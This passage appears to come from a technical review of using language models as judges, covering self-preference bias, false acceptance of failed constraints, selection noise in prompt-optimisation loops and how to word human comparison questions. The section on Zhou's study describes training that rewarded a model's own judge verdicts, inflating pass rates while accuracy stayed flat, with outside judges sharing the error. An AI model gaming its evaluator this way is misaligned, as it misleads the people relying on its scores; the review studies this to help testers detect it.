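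Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat consistently chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%, so its self-preference was +30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was at the other extreme, with 19.3% against 42.2%, or −22.9 points. Of the 20 models, eight favoured themselves, nine favoured others and three were close to neutral. Seven performed poorly on a separate test with obvious differences in quality, so their results mean little. Among the other 13, six favoured themselves by more than 8 points and four favoured others by more than 8.

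These estimates depend heavily on the two models that decided which answers were equal. The two models' scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the gap allowed within a pair. Claude's negative figure could mean that it judges itself harshly, or that GPT-5 and Gemini overrate its answers. However, human experts agreed with the equal-or-unequal classification on 79.8% of deliberately difficult pairs, which gives it some support.

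Subtracting the baseline does not remove a judge's general taste in style, although Yang and colleagues also claim that it does. Each pair of other models' answers enters the baseline twice, once with each answer as the target, so the baseline equals half the share of pairs on which the judge gives a stable verdict. Subtracting it therefore corrects for inconsistency but not for style, so a judge that likes and writes long answers would still appear to favour itself.

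Whether to call that self-preference depends on the purpose. Researchers studying whether models recognise their own writing would want to exclude it, but those testing a self-judged benchmark should include it, because it still raises the score beyond what quality warrants.

The breakdown by task type is less reliable than the overall results. For text generation, the paper reports Gemma-3-27B's self-preference as −12 points in one place and about +12 in another.

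### Human labels and unrelated judges

Human preferences can also serve as the measure of quality. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) collected them for 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. Annotators compared each pair on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. Twelve judges then compared the same pairs.

To measure self-preference, Mikhailov and colleagues ask whether a judge favours answers from its own model or family more than people do, and more than unrelated judges do. Here is a simple version with invented numbers:

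| Who compares the answers | How often they choose the GPT answer | Excess over people |
|---|---|---|
| People | 48% | – |
| Unrelated judges | 53% | 5 points |
| GPT judge | 60% | 12 points |

Subtracting the unrelated judges' excess of 5 points from the GPT judge's 12 leaves a self-preference of 7 points. The 5 points cannot be favouritism, so they must come from something that judges share. One possibility is a preference for longer answers, since ten of the twelve real judges chose the longer answer more often than people did.

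If the judges and human raters all compare the same pairs, the human figure cancels out and self-preference is 60 − 53 = 7 points. The human labels are still useful for measuring the other 5 points of error. An outside judge would make that error too, so replacing the in-loop judge would not remove it.

In the real data, nine of the twelve pairings of a judge and a related model showed a self-preference of 5.2 to 11.0 points, the highest being GPT-5's preference for GPT-4's answers. But judges did not always favour models from their own family. GPT-4o-mini favoured its own answers by 10.0 points but disfavoured GPT-4's by 7.0, and Llama-3.3-70B disfavoured its own by 3.2.

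The average was 5.7 points for overall quality, 5.3 for naturalness and 1.7 for safety. The low safety figure is not very informative, because people declared a tie in 94.6% of the safety comparisons, so judges had few real differences to misjudge.

Only one annotator labelled each comparison before a reviewer checked it, so we cannot use the dataset to measure how often two people would have agreed. The control judges may not be fully independent of GPT, because developers often train models on other models' outputs. If a control judge has learned some of GPT's style, a GPT judge's self-preference would look smaller than it is.

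Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) use similar logic for numerical scores in *Play Favorites*. Their statistical model compares a judge's scores for its own answers with its scores for other models' answers, after adjusting for quality as rated by an independent party, such as human experts. They found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers and those of related models. Roytburg and colleagues object that this method does not separate deserved wins from undeserved ones.

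### Constraints that code can check

Code can check whether an output meets some requirements, such as "no commas", without a person or another model deciding what is correct. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) uses this approach with IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts with such requirements. Twelve models produced outputs and then judged whether each output met each requirement.

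The measure is a ratio of false acceptance rates:

self-preference ratio = false acceptance rate on the judge's own outputs ÷ average false acceptance rate on unrelated models' outputs

A ratio of 1 means that the judge is equally lenient towards its own failures and everyone else's. Pombal and colleagues calculated the same ratio on LiveCodeBench, where judges predict whether a program passes a particular test, and on HealthBench, where the majority verdict of five models takes the place of a known answer. The table gives the results for six of the twelve judges:

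| Judge | IFEval (95% interval) | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 (0.48–2.53) | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.30 (0.81–1.85) | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.30 (1.11–1.48) | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 (0.98–1.27) | 1.34 | 0.71 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 1.08 (1.02–1.14) | 1.03 | 1.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 (0.64–1.32) | 1.78 | 0.93 |

On IFEval, 11 of the 12 judges had a ratio above 1, but the difference was statistically significant for only two, Qwen3-235B and Gemma-3-27B. If the judges were independent and each equally likely to fall above or below 1, at least 11 would fall above it about 0.3% of the time. They are not independent, because they all marked the same outputs, so the pattern is suggestive but weaker evidence than the 0.3% figure implies.

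According to the abstract, judges can be more than 50% more likely to pass a failed requirement when the output is their own. No judge favours its own IFEval outputs by that much. The claim fits LiveCodeBench better, where GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass its own failures as those of unrelated models. A ratio this large can arise when a judge almost never passes other models' failures, because the denominator is then tiny.

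A judge could also produce part of these ratios without favouring its own model. GPT-5's failed programs contain mistakes it missed while writing them, and it may well miss the same mistakes while judging. Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference persists when they control for difficulty and judge quality. But the basic ratio compares a judge's own failures with other models' failures on different requirements, so it lacks the case-by-case matching that Roytburg and colleagues used.

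Self-preference on IFEval was considerably worse when the judge compared two outputs directly than when it marked requirements one at a time or gave a score. A majority vote of five judges from different model families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it. On HealthBench, where many criteria are subjective, self-preference shifted scores by up to 10 points.

### Accepting a correction

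Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, also used IFEval. They tested whether a model resists valid corrections to its own writing and found no detectable effect.

A model wrote a draft that failed a requirement according to IFEval's official checking program. Guey and Bougault then generated small edits and kept one that fixed the failure without causing new ones, according to the same program. The model that wrote the draft was asked, in the same conversation, whether to accept the edit. A model from another family, which had not seen that conversation, also decided whether to accept it. Neither model was told that a program had approved the edit.

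Across 85 drafts from four model families, the model that wrote the draft rejected 15.3% of the good edits, and the other models rejected 20.4%. The difference is −5.1 points, with a 95% interval from −12.9 to +2.7. At face value, this makes it unlikely that models resist good edits to their own drafts much more than other models do. Guey and Bougault more cautiously say that the sample cannot exclude effects smaller than about 13 points.

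This caution is sensible because the comparison mixes the effect of authorship with reviewer strictness. The author models in all four families rejected between 13.7% and 17.5% of the edits, while the outside reviewers rejected between 8.8% and 43.6%. The Llama drafts happened to get especially strict reviewers, so their gap of −28.2 points has little to do with Llama. In the two families with more lenient reviewers, GPT and Gemini, the gap was slightly positive (about +4 points combined) and well within chance. A cleaner design would have all the other models review each draft.

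When authors rejected a good edit, 38 of their 39 stated reasons cited a supposed flaw, such as a broken rhyme scheme, and the other was a plain preference for the original. But a model classified these reasons, and they may not be what led to the rejections.

#### Why this can differ from scoring

A judge that scores an output has to find any faults itself. A model that left out a required title when writing may also miss the omission when judging. An editor who proposes adding the title has already found the fault, so the model only has to decide whether the change is sensible.

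A judge that compares two models' answers can favour its own, but a model deciding whether to accept a small edit to its own answer wrote nearly every word of both versions, so self-preference gives it little reason to choose one over the other. Models also tend to accept suggestions, which would further hide any preference for the original.

The two studies also used different requirements. Guey and Bougault kept only those that a single small edit could satisfy, and left out most of those that involve counting many words or sentences, while Pombal and colleagues used the whole benchmark. Guey and Bougault also measured how often a model rejects a good correction, whereas scores on a self-judged benchmark are inflated when the judge accepts a bad output. The two results do not conflict, because a model could accept every useful correction and still pass many of its own failures.

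### Mostly competence or mostly bias?

The best evidence that self-preference reflects competence is that much of it disappears under a control. Strong models are usually correct when they prefer their own answers, and judges that pick their own worse answers usually pick other models' worse answers almost as often. In Yang and colleagues' test, slightly more models favoured others than favoured themselves. On IFEval, where the right verdict is not in dispute, most ratios are close to 1.

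The evidence of bias is strongest for the judges developers are most likely to use. On AlpacaEval, the controlled excess grew from zero in the smallest Qwen models to 11.9 points in the largest one tested. A weak judge's many random errors hide any favouritism, while a strong judge makes fewer errors, and a larger share of them may benefit its own model. The PRIMEAPE results also suggest bias, with a self-preference of 5 points or more in most of the related pairs.

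Judges probably pick their own outputs mostly because those outputs are better, but some capable judges also favour their own outputs enough to change the result of a close comparison. This bias appears to be weaker for checkable constraints than for general quality, although the IFEval intervals for the strongest models are too wide to be sure. All of these experiments used text, so they do not show how a model such as UniCorn judges its own pictures.

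The distinction between favouritism and poor judging matters less for a self-judged benchmark, because every failure that the judge passes inflates the score either way.

### What self-preference does to a measured gain

A steady self-preference can give a model a false lead over its rivals, but not a false gain over its own earlier version. Suppose a judge wrongly passes 50% of unrelated models' failures and 65% of its own model's, a ratio of 1.3, which matches the ratio for Qwen3-235B on IFEval. If the model fails 20% of its constraints, self-preference adds 3 points (20% × 15 points) to its score, which could decide a close contest with a rival.

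Suppose the earlier version failed 30% of its constraints and the judge favoured it equally. Self-preference then adds 4.5 points to the old score and 3 to the new one, so the measured gain is 1.5 points too small. Self-preference inflates the gain only if it adds more points to the new score than to the old one. That can happen if optimisation moves the outputs towards what the judge overrates, or if the judge changes with the system, as it does in UniCycle. A tester should therefore measure self-preference separately for the old and new systems.

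The most useful estimator for this purpose combines Pombal and colleagues' program-checked verdicts with Roytburg and colleagues' matching. The tester gives the same instructions to the old system, the new system and several unrelated models, then uses code to find outputs that fail a constraint. The in-loop judge marks these failed outputs. If it passes a larger share of the new system's failures than of the unrelated models' failures on the same constraints, it favours the new system. If this excess is larger than the old system's, part of the gain is false.

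To detect a difference between false acceptance rates of about 45% and 55% with 80% power, a tester needs roughly 400 failed constraints from each source, or somewhat fewer if the matching works well. A system that fails one constraint in five would have to attempt about 2,000 to produce 400 failures. Strong systems fail less often, which is probably why the interval for GPT-5 on IFEval runs from half to two and a half times the rate for unrelated models.

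## Checking a gain without human raters

Code that finds failed constraints can also measure a gain without a judge. Of the three checks that need no human raters, this one uses the fewest resources. Running both systems on prompts that the loop never used takes more, because the systems have to produce new outputs, and having an outside judge score those outputs takes even more. A gain can pass one check and fail another, because each check tests a different explanation of the higher score.

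### Programmatic checks

The IFEval benchmark uses short programs to check 25 types of requirement, such as a minimum number of words. The tester runs these programs on the outputs of both systems and compares the results.

The score can be the share of constraints satisfied, or the share of prompts on which the output satisfies every constraint. The second is much stricter. If each prompt has five constraints and failures are independent, a system that satisfies 90% of constraints will satisfy all five on only about 59% of prompts. A tester should choose the score before seeing the results.

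Having the in-loop judge mark the same constraints is also useful. If the pass rate rises from 70% to 85% by the judge's marking but from 68% to 72% by the programs' marking, 11 of the judge's 15 points do not come from better outputs.

#### Where model judges are least reliable

In *Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how well different evaluators agree with people. Three experts marked a random sample of 1,000 constraints. The researchers compared the experts' verdicts with those of a model judging its own output, a single separate judge, and a pipeline that uses scripts for length, formatting and keywords and a judge from another model family for everything else.

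The table gives Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The last column gives the separate judge's false acceptance rate.

| Constraint type | Model judging itself | Separate judge | Combined pipeline | Failures passed by the separate judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.42 | 0.48 | 1.00 (script) | 18.6% |
| Formatting | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.99 (script) | 10.1% |
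| Keywords | 0.78 | 0.81 | 1.00 (script) | 5.4% |
| Meaning | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.85 (judge) | 8.2% |
| Logical relations | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.80 (judge) | 12.7% |

Model judges did worst on length, the easiest constraint to check with code. Using a separate judge instead of self-judging barely reduced the error, but using a script eliminated it.

The published figures are slightly inconsistent. The separate judge agreed with the experts on 71.2% of length constraints. With yes-or-no verdicts, that allows a kappa of at most 0.47, but the reported kappa is 0.48. This discrepancy doesn't matter here because the difference between judge and script is far larger.

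Zhao and colleagues' explanation for the improvement on meaning is less convincing. They attribute the pipeline's 0.85 to the absence of self-preference, but a single separate judge, which should already avoid most self-preference, reached only 0.74. Something else in the pipeline probably accounts for most of the improvement.

#### What code cannot check

Code can only check whether a text meets a requirement literally. It can confirm that the text contains the word "climate" three times, but not that the word belongs in those places. It cannot check whether an explanation is detailed or a tone is polite. In this pipeline, GPT-4o first split each instruction into constraints, so a script could also enforce a limit that GPT-4o had extracted incorrectly.

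Code can check much less in images. Without a model, a program can check the file's size and format and the colours of its pixels, but little else. To count frogs, it needs an object detector, which is a trained model that makes its own errors. A tester should therefore treat the detector as an outside judge, not as a programmatic check.

A gain measured by code cannot come from fitting the judge's errors. It can still come from luck if the developer chose the system using the same prompts, and it does not show that the system got better at following constraints the code doesn't check. If a developer trains a system against the checking programs, its outputs may satisfy the coded constraints but get worse in other respects.

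### Unused prompts

In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) studied luck in isolation. They had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). In each round the model wrote four new versions of the instruction. The loop adopted the best one if it beat the current version on a small selection set, and reused that set for up to 20 rounds.

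Code compared every answer with a known one, so a judge's errors could not inflate the score. Hu and Tang also scored instructions on 600 items they had not used in the selection.

#### A model of selection noise

Their model divides each candidate's measured gain into three parts:

measured gain = true gain + shared error + own error

The shared error is the same for all four candidates, because they face the same items and the same current instruction. A candidate's own error depends on how well those items happen to suit it. Picking the highest measured gain favours candidates whose own error is positive. If the items are fresh and the gains and errors are normally distributed, the winner's measured gain exceeds its true gain on average by:

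overstatement = m × e² ÷ √(s² + e²)

Here s is the spread of true gains among the candidates, and e is the standard deviation of their own errors. The factor m is the expected maximum of a set of standard normal draws, one per candidate, and is about 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for sixteen.

For example, suppose s is 7 points and e is 5.6 points with 16 items, which is in the range that Hu and Tang measured. The overstatement is then 3.6 points. With 256 items, e falls to 1.4 points and the overstatement falls to 0.3 points.

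The rule that a candidate must beat the current version increases the bias when most candidates are harmful. Suppose a candidate is worse than the current version by one standard error. It will still look better about 16% of the time, and in those cases its measured gain will exceed its true gain by about 1.5 standard errors. Harmful candidates were common in these experiments, where after the first round only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the current instruction, depending on the model and task.

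For instructions adopted in the first round with 16 items, the formula predicted an average overstatement of 9.0 points, and the observed average was 9.1. It was less accurate for individual settings. For the smaller model on TREC, for example, it predicted 5.9 points, but the observed overstatement was 1.9. The formula does not cover later rounds, in which the loop reuses items that have already influenced the current instruction.

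#### How much of the reported gain disappeared

Hu and Tang measured the effect of reusing a selection set. They wrote down their hypotheses in advance and ran each condition eight times. After 20 rounds, scores on a 16-item selection set exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points. With 256 items, the excess was 1 to 5 points.

In some cases the whole gain was luck. When Qwen3.5-4B started from an instruction that was already good, the reported gains from loops with 16 items were 12.5 points on TREC and 14.1 on Banking77, but held-out accuracy fell by 2.2 points on TREC and did not change on Banking77. The reported gain was also too high for GEPA, an automatic prompt optimiser. With 16 validation items, it was 18.8 points on Banking77, but the held-out gain was 1.2.

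In loops with 16 selection items, the self-reported gain was 10.8 points too high on average. An audit that scored the starting and final versions on 64 unused items removed this bias. It also cut the typical (root-mean-square) error of a single estimate from 15.5 points to 5.7, which is still almost as large as the average real gain of 6.2 points. An audit of 64 items therefore corrects the average of many reported gains, but it often cannot show whether a particular gain is real.

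A tester can work out how many prompts are enough. If q is the share of prompts on which exactly one of the two systems succeeds, g is the gain and n is the number of prompts, then:

standard error of the gain = √((q − g²) ÷ n)

With q at 20% and a gain of 5 points, the standard error is 5.6 points for 64 prompts and 1.8 for 600. The gain is therefore indistinguishable from zero with 64 prompts and fairly clear with 600.

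#### The same loss with a judge

Small selection sets cause the same problem when a judge does the scoring. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) used GEPA to improve the two prompts of an agent that searches for information and writes reports with citations. The reward came mostly from judges that checked whether each cited source was relevant and supported the claim.

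On the 24 tasks used for selection, the score rose from 0.672 to 0.874, a gain of 0.202. On 500 tasks about topics that had not appeared in the optimisation, the score rose from 0.702 to 0.781, a gain of 0.079 (95% interval 0.051 to 0.107). The gain on new topics was less than half as large, but still well beyond chance.

Lumer and colleagues attribute the missing part of the gain to selecting the prompt on a small sample with a noisy judge, rather than to memorisation. Nearly half of the winning prompt consisted of answers copied from the training tasks, but those answers earned no extra reward, even on the exact questions they came from.

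Testing on unused prompts reveals whether a gain came from luck or memorised answers, but it doesn't correct the judge's errors. A system that has learned to produce outputs the judge wrongly passes will usually produce them on new prompts too.

### An outside judge

The tester gives an outside judge the frozen outputs of both systems, hides which system wrote which, and asks about one constraint at a time. The tester then measures the gain as the difference between the two systems' scores, since a strict judge may score both lower than the in-loop judge did and still find the same gain.

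A judge from another model family can still be part of the loop. Zhao and colleagues proposed a prompting method that adds sentences to an instruction to reconcile competing requirements. The model that evaluated the outputs came from a different family, but it had also filtered the candidate sentences, so it was still an in-loop judge for constraints on meaning.

#### A selector that matches its evaluator

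Rawal, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) show in *Flash-BoN* how much a shared judge can matter. Their method generates many rough drafts of a picture, lets a model select the best, and finishes only that one. They tried several selectors, scored the resulting pictures with several metrics, and compared the scores in every case with those of the same image model without selection.

The gains were largest when the selector was also the metric: 270% for ImageReward, 40% for HPSv3 and 26% for VQAScore. General vision-language models, which were not among the metrics, produced gains of 6% to 14% on every metric when used as selectors.

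The 270% gain is less dramatic than it looks because ImageReward's starting score was low, which inflates any percentage increase. Some of the extra gain is real, since a selector that measures the same thing as the metric will also find more of the pictures that are better in that respect. But Rawal and colleagues show examples of the shared model accepting pictures with clear faults and rejecting sound ones, so the smaller gain that appears on every metric is the safer estimate.

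#### Gains that survived a change of judge

*ConceptMix++* (Gan, Tinaz and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4o rewrite image prompts over five rounds, using its own verdicts on the pictures. GPT-4o also gave the final score. A picture passed only if it met every criterion, and each prompt in the test described here had five criteria.

To check whether the prompts had merely come to suit GPT-4o, the researchers repeated the optimisation with InternVL3-8B as the in-loop judge and kept GPT-4o as the evaluator:

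| Image model | Original prompts | GPT-4o as in-loop judge | InternVL3-8B as in-loop judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 0.292 | 0.419 | 0.386 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.226 | 0.354 | 0.358 |
| Playground v2.5 | 0.117 | 0.199 | 0.197 |

The gain was almost unchanged for two of the models, and DALL·E 3 kept about three quarters of its gain. Errors that only GPT-4o makes therefore explain little of the gain.

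GPT-4o apparently still wrote the new prompts in the second loop, so it was not completely outside that loop. Gan and colleagues also used no human raters, so the experiment cannot exclude errors that GPT-4o and InternVL3-8B share. Lumer and colleagues likewise report that their research agent's gain persisted under a judge from another model family, but that result has the same limitation.

If a gain also appears when an outside judge scores the outputs, it is unlikely to come from errors specific to the in-loop judge, and it cannot come from that judge's preference for outputs from its own model family. Errors that both judges share could still explain the gain, and there is now direct evidence of how large such errors can become.

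### When outside judges share the error

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) used school mathematics problems in its main experiment because their correct answers are known. Qwen3-4B answered each problem four times, then judged its own answers without seeing the correct one. Training made the answers it accepted more likely and the ones it rejected less likely. The model had to answer in a compact format with its usual reasoning switched off, which kept its accuracy low.

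To test the gain, code checked whether each final answer exactly matched the known solution. Neither the judge nor the training process had access to the results. On 1,319 problems not used in training, the judge's pass rate rose from 71.6% to 93.8% (the mean of three runs), while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%.

A control run kept everything else the same but rewarded answers that matched the known solution. The gap between pass rate and accuracy stayed about the same, and accuracy rose by about 3 points. The inflation therefore came from rewarding the judge's verdicts, not from the training method. The newly accepted wrong answers were shorter on average than before and no more elaborate, with a tidy structure and faulty arithmetic.

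#### Transfer to other model families

Zhou then gave the same answers to judges not used in the training. The table shows one of the three runs. Its last column combines the acceptance rates with the model's accuracy to estimate the gain each judge's scores would have shown.

| Judge | Wrong answers passed before | Wrong answers passed after | Gain the judge would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (in-loop) | 65.1% | 90.6% | about 20 points |
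| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% | about 19 points |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% | about 15 points |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% | about 12 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% | about 5 points |
| Panel: Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama must all accept | 43.8% | 55.2% | about 7 points |

The real change was slightly negative. Replacing the in-loop judge with one from another family would have reduced the false gain, by about three quarters in Llama's case. But scores would still have risen under every judge, so a tester who checked only whether they rose would have reached the wrong conclusion with any of them.

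The panel accepted an answer only if all three judges did, yet it still passed 55% of the wrong ones. That was the lowest rate of the three runs, which averaged 65%. The panel was hardly stricter than Llama alone. All three judges accepted 581 of the same wrong answers, compared with about 497 if their errors had been independent.

Zhou explains this with a simple model in which every judge responds to how plausible an answer looks. Training makes wrong answers look more plausible, so all the judges accept more of them. Changing the voting rule does not help when every judge accepts a wrong answer.

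Using the panel as the reward raised the panel's false acceptance rate from 41% to 73%. It also raised the rate for Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, from 56% to 85%.

#### The limit on the gap

The distance between pass rate and accuracy can never exceed the share of wrong answers:

pass rate − accuracy ≤ 1 − accuracy

A pass rate cannot exceed 100%, so the gap between the judge's pass rate and the model's true accuracy can be at most 1 minus that accuracy. The size of the gap matters relative to this limit. In the main experiment, the limit was 0.79 and the gap reached 0.74. When the same model could reason at length, its accuracy on a related set of problems was 0.84, so the limit was 0.16, and the gap was 0.09 in a single run. On TruthfulQA, a test of factual answers on which the model started at 0.89, the judge slightly understated accuracy.

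The limit is useful for constraints too. If a system really satisfies 90% of its constraints, a judge can overstate that score by at most 10 points. The limit is looser when the score counts only prompts where the system satisfies every constraint. In the earlier example with five constraints per prompt, accuracy would be 59% and the judge could overstate it by up to 41 points.

#### Making the judge answer first

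Telling the judge to solve each problem itself and to reject when uncertain did little, and it still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers on a sample of 128 problems. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing, and accepted the candidate answer only if the two matched. The false acceptance rate fell to 1.2%, even though the judge could see the candidate answer throughout.

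A judge that solves the problem independently passes a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. This judge solved about 93% of the problems, so if it were judging independently, it should have passed at most about 7% of wrong answers. It passed 71.9% of them, which shows that the candidate's answer was influencing it.

The new procedure required the judge to answer first and replaced its opinion with a check for a match. The experiment does not show how much each change contributed, but a tester can adopt both.

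The method also needs a judge that can do the task. In a programming experiment without training, the in-loop judge picked the program it judged best out of 16. When a judge with 8 billion parameters wrote its own solution first, the gap between the selected programs' pass rate and their true success rate fell from 0.378 to 0.227. With a judge of 1.7 billion parameters, the gap grew from 0.588 to 0.637 because most of the judge's own solutions were wrong.

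#### How general the effect is

Inflation also occurred with models other than Qwen, but not in every run. With Gemma-3-12B as both author and judge, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs while accuracy stayed flat, and the other two runs showed no inflation. The effect was weaker with Llama-3.1-8B in both roles. Llama initially passed only 13% of its own wrong answers, so training had fewer errors to reinforce.

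Stronger judges did somewhat better. The figure fell from 90.6% with the smallest Qwen judge to 76.6% with the largest. All of these judges had at most 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. In the rubric experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, three much larger outside judges detected the errors that a weak training judge had rewarded. The failure of a panel of small models on arithmetic therefore does not prove that a panel of the best models would fail on the same answers.

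### From arithmetic to constraints

The arithmetic result applies most directly to constraints that require counting or calculation, such as a word limit. A judge can estimate that a text is about the right length without counting the words, which could explain the low agreement on length that Zhao and colleagues found. Code can check most of these constraints in text, so a tester rarely needs a judge for them.

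Judges start with a lower false acceptance rate on constraints about meaning. Zhou estimates the risk of inflation by multiplying the judge's initial false acceptance rate by the share of wrong answers. In the arithmetic experiment, this was 0.65 × 0.79, or about 0.51. The separate judge in the constraint study wrongly accepted 8.2% of responses that failed constraints on meaning. If a system failed a fifth of such constraints, the product would be less than 0.02, so training would have far fewer errors to reinforce. Training can still increase these errors, as it did with the weak judge in the rubric experiment.

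Having the judge answer first is harder to apply to open-ended instructions. A mathematics problem has one correct answer, but there are many good ways to write a polite refusal in under 100 words, so a judge that wrote its own refusal could not check the candidate's by matching the two. Zhou limits the claim to answers that code can match exactly and leaves open-ended outputs to future work.

Part of the idea could still work for constraints with a definite value. For the picture of seven frogs, the tester could show an outside judge the picture without the prompt, ask how many frogs are in it, and use code to compare the answer with seven. The judge could miscount, but it could not take the answer from the prompt. This would not help with a constraint such as "looks peaceful", which has no such value.

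### When human raters are still needed

Human raters add little if code can check every constraint that matters and the gain holds on several hundred previously unused prompts. That result shows that the model follows those constraints better. The checks don't measure whether the outputs are pleasant to read or look at, so a developer who also claims better general quality still needs human raters.

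Human raters are needed when much of the gain is on constraints that only a judge can score. If an outside judge also finds a gain on these constraints, the outputs may be better, or both judges may be making the same mistakes. Adding more judges of the same kind won't show which is true. Most image systems need human raters because code can check few of their constraints.

Human raters are also needed when outside judges disagree about the size of a gain. In the arithmetic experiment, Llama measured a gain of 5 points and Gemma measured 12, but the true gain was about zero, so a figure between the two would also have been wrong. A tester with a small budget can have raters focus on the new system's outputs that the outside judge passed, along with the old system's outputs for the same prompts, because shared errors distort the result most there. That sample can reveal false acceptances,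 but it cannot replace a comparison on randomly chosen prompts because it leaves out the new system's outputs that the judge failed.

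## Writing a comparison question that puts constraints first

In a human comparison, the wording of the question determines what the raters' choice measures. Suppose an instruction asks for a product description of at most 80 words, in three bullets, with the price and without the word "premium". Output A meets all four constraints in flat prose. Output B is livelier but has 96 words, so it meets only three. Raters could pick either output, depending on what the tester asks.

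### Four questions about the same pair

The simplest question is which output the rater prefers overall. Each rater then has to decide whether the livelier prose is worth 16 extra words. An editor with room for 80 words would choose A, while someone reading for pleasure would probably choose B. A majority for B would show that raters prefer it, but not that the system that wrote it follows instructions.

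Researchers have collected a lot of data on image models this way. For *HPSv3* (2025), a model that predicts which picture people will prefer, annotators chose between two pictures by considering looks, match with the prompt and overall coherence together, with no fixed standard. Between 9 and 19 people judged each pair, so the majority verdict is fairly stable, but it does not show whether a picture won because it matched the prompt or because it looked good.

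A tester can instead ask about constraints and quality separately. Ye, Ye and colleagues (2026) did this for StruPO, a program that rewrites image prompts, in *From Structural Feedback to Prompt Policies*. Fifteen annotators compared pictures for 2,000 prompts, judging looks and consistency with the original prompt separately. StruPO won 54% of the comparisons on looks against an earlier program, Promptist, and lost 24%. Its lead on consistency was much smaller, with 36% won and 27% lost. In the product example, A wins on constraints and B wins on quality, so separate questions don't give an overall winner.

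A weighted score of constraint-following and prose quality can rank a response that misses some constraints above one that meets them all. Suppose raters give response A's prose 4 out of 10 and response B's prose 8. A meets all its constraints and B meets three quarters of them, so with equal weights A scores 0.70 and B scores 0.775. A wins only if constraints receive more than about 62% of the weight, and the instruction doesn't specify the weight.

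Multiplying the two parts does not put constraints first either. Singh, Eyasir and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing*, multiply the share of requirements that a story meets by a score for its structure, so that a story needs both to do well. The same calculation with the quality scores above gives A 0.40 and B 0.60. (Singh and colleagues also report the two parts separately, which avoids the problem.)

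Under the constraints-first criterion, the rater chooses the output that better satisfies the constraints and considers quality only if the two are equal on constraints. If c stands for constraint satisfaction and q for quality, A beats B when:

c(A) > c(B), or c(A) = c(B) and q(A) > q(B)

With constraints first, the judge compares quality only when two responses tie on constraints, just as a dictionary uses the second letter only when the first letters match. If response A meets a constraint that response B misses, A wins, even if B's quality is higher.

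| Question | Result for A and B |
|---|---|
| Overall preference | depends on the rater's taste |
| Separate questions | A on constraints, B on quality |
| Weighted score, 50% constraints | B, by 0.775 to 0.70 |
| Weighted score, 70% constraints | A, by 0.82 to 0.765 |
| Constraints-first | A |

The in-loop judge has to answer the same question as the human raters. If the judge picks the better output overall while the raters put constraints first, the judge–human gap will reflect the different questions as well as the judge's errors.

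### Following an instruction and sounding good

Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) made this distinction early in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*. Their test for judges, LLMBar, has 419 pairs in which one output follows the instruction and the other departs from it, often in a more engaging tone or a neater format. For some pairs, a weak model answered the real instruction, while a stronger writer gave a polished answer to a similar but different one.

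Two experts had to choose the output that better followed the instruction, and they agreed on 94% of a sample of 80 pairs. Zeng and colleagues contrast this with agreement of 66% and 63% in two earlier collections of general preferences. This contrast overstates the effect of the question because they had removed or rewritten pairs with no objective difference, which makes agreement easier. The 63%, from Zheng and colleagues' chatbot comparisons, also counts ties; without ties, people agreed about 80% of the time.

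An experiment with GPT-4 isolates the effect of wording better because it used the same pairs with each prompt. When asked only to choose the better output, GPT-4 was correct 77.2% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 83.7% when the prompt added general rules, including one to prioritize whether the output honestly carries out the instruction. Newer judges score much higher on LLMBar, so they may gain less from such rules.

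Naming a criterion does not guarantee that a judge will apply it. *VisionQ* (Vu, Nguyen et al., 2026) asked models which of several pictures was best on a stated criterion, such as sharpness. The correct answer was the picture that the original researchers had claimed was best. When the question was changed to "Which output is better overall?", six models kept between 86% and 97% of their accuracy. This may be partly because the claimed winner was usually the researchers' own method, which could have been best on several criteria.

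Vu and colleagues told their human raters to judge pictures by the stated criterion, not by attractiveness, but they did not ask people the overall question. A tester could ask a second group of raters that question. If both groups give nearly the same answers, the first group may be ignoring the constraints, or the outputs that satisfy the constraints may also be the more attractive ones.

#### The 30-pair study

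Singh and colleagues tested whether a model judge agrees with people more on constraints than on quality. They used pairs of short stories by six language models. In each pair, one story was written from a complete instruction and the other as the requirements arrived over several turns. One person compared each of 30 pairs without knowing which was which, first on constraints and then on overall writing quality. The scale had five levels, from "A clearly better" to "B clearly better", with a tie in the middle.

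The model's choice was in the same direction as the person's on 63.3% of the pairs for constraints and 40.0% for quality. Weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones, was 0.544 for constraints and 0.078 for quality.

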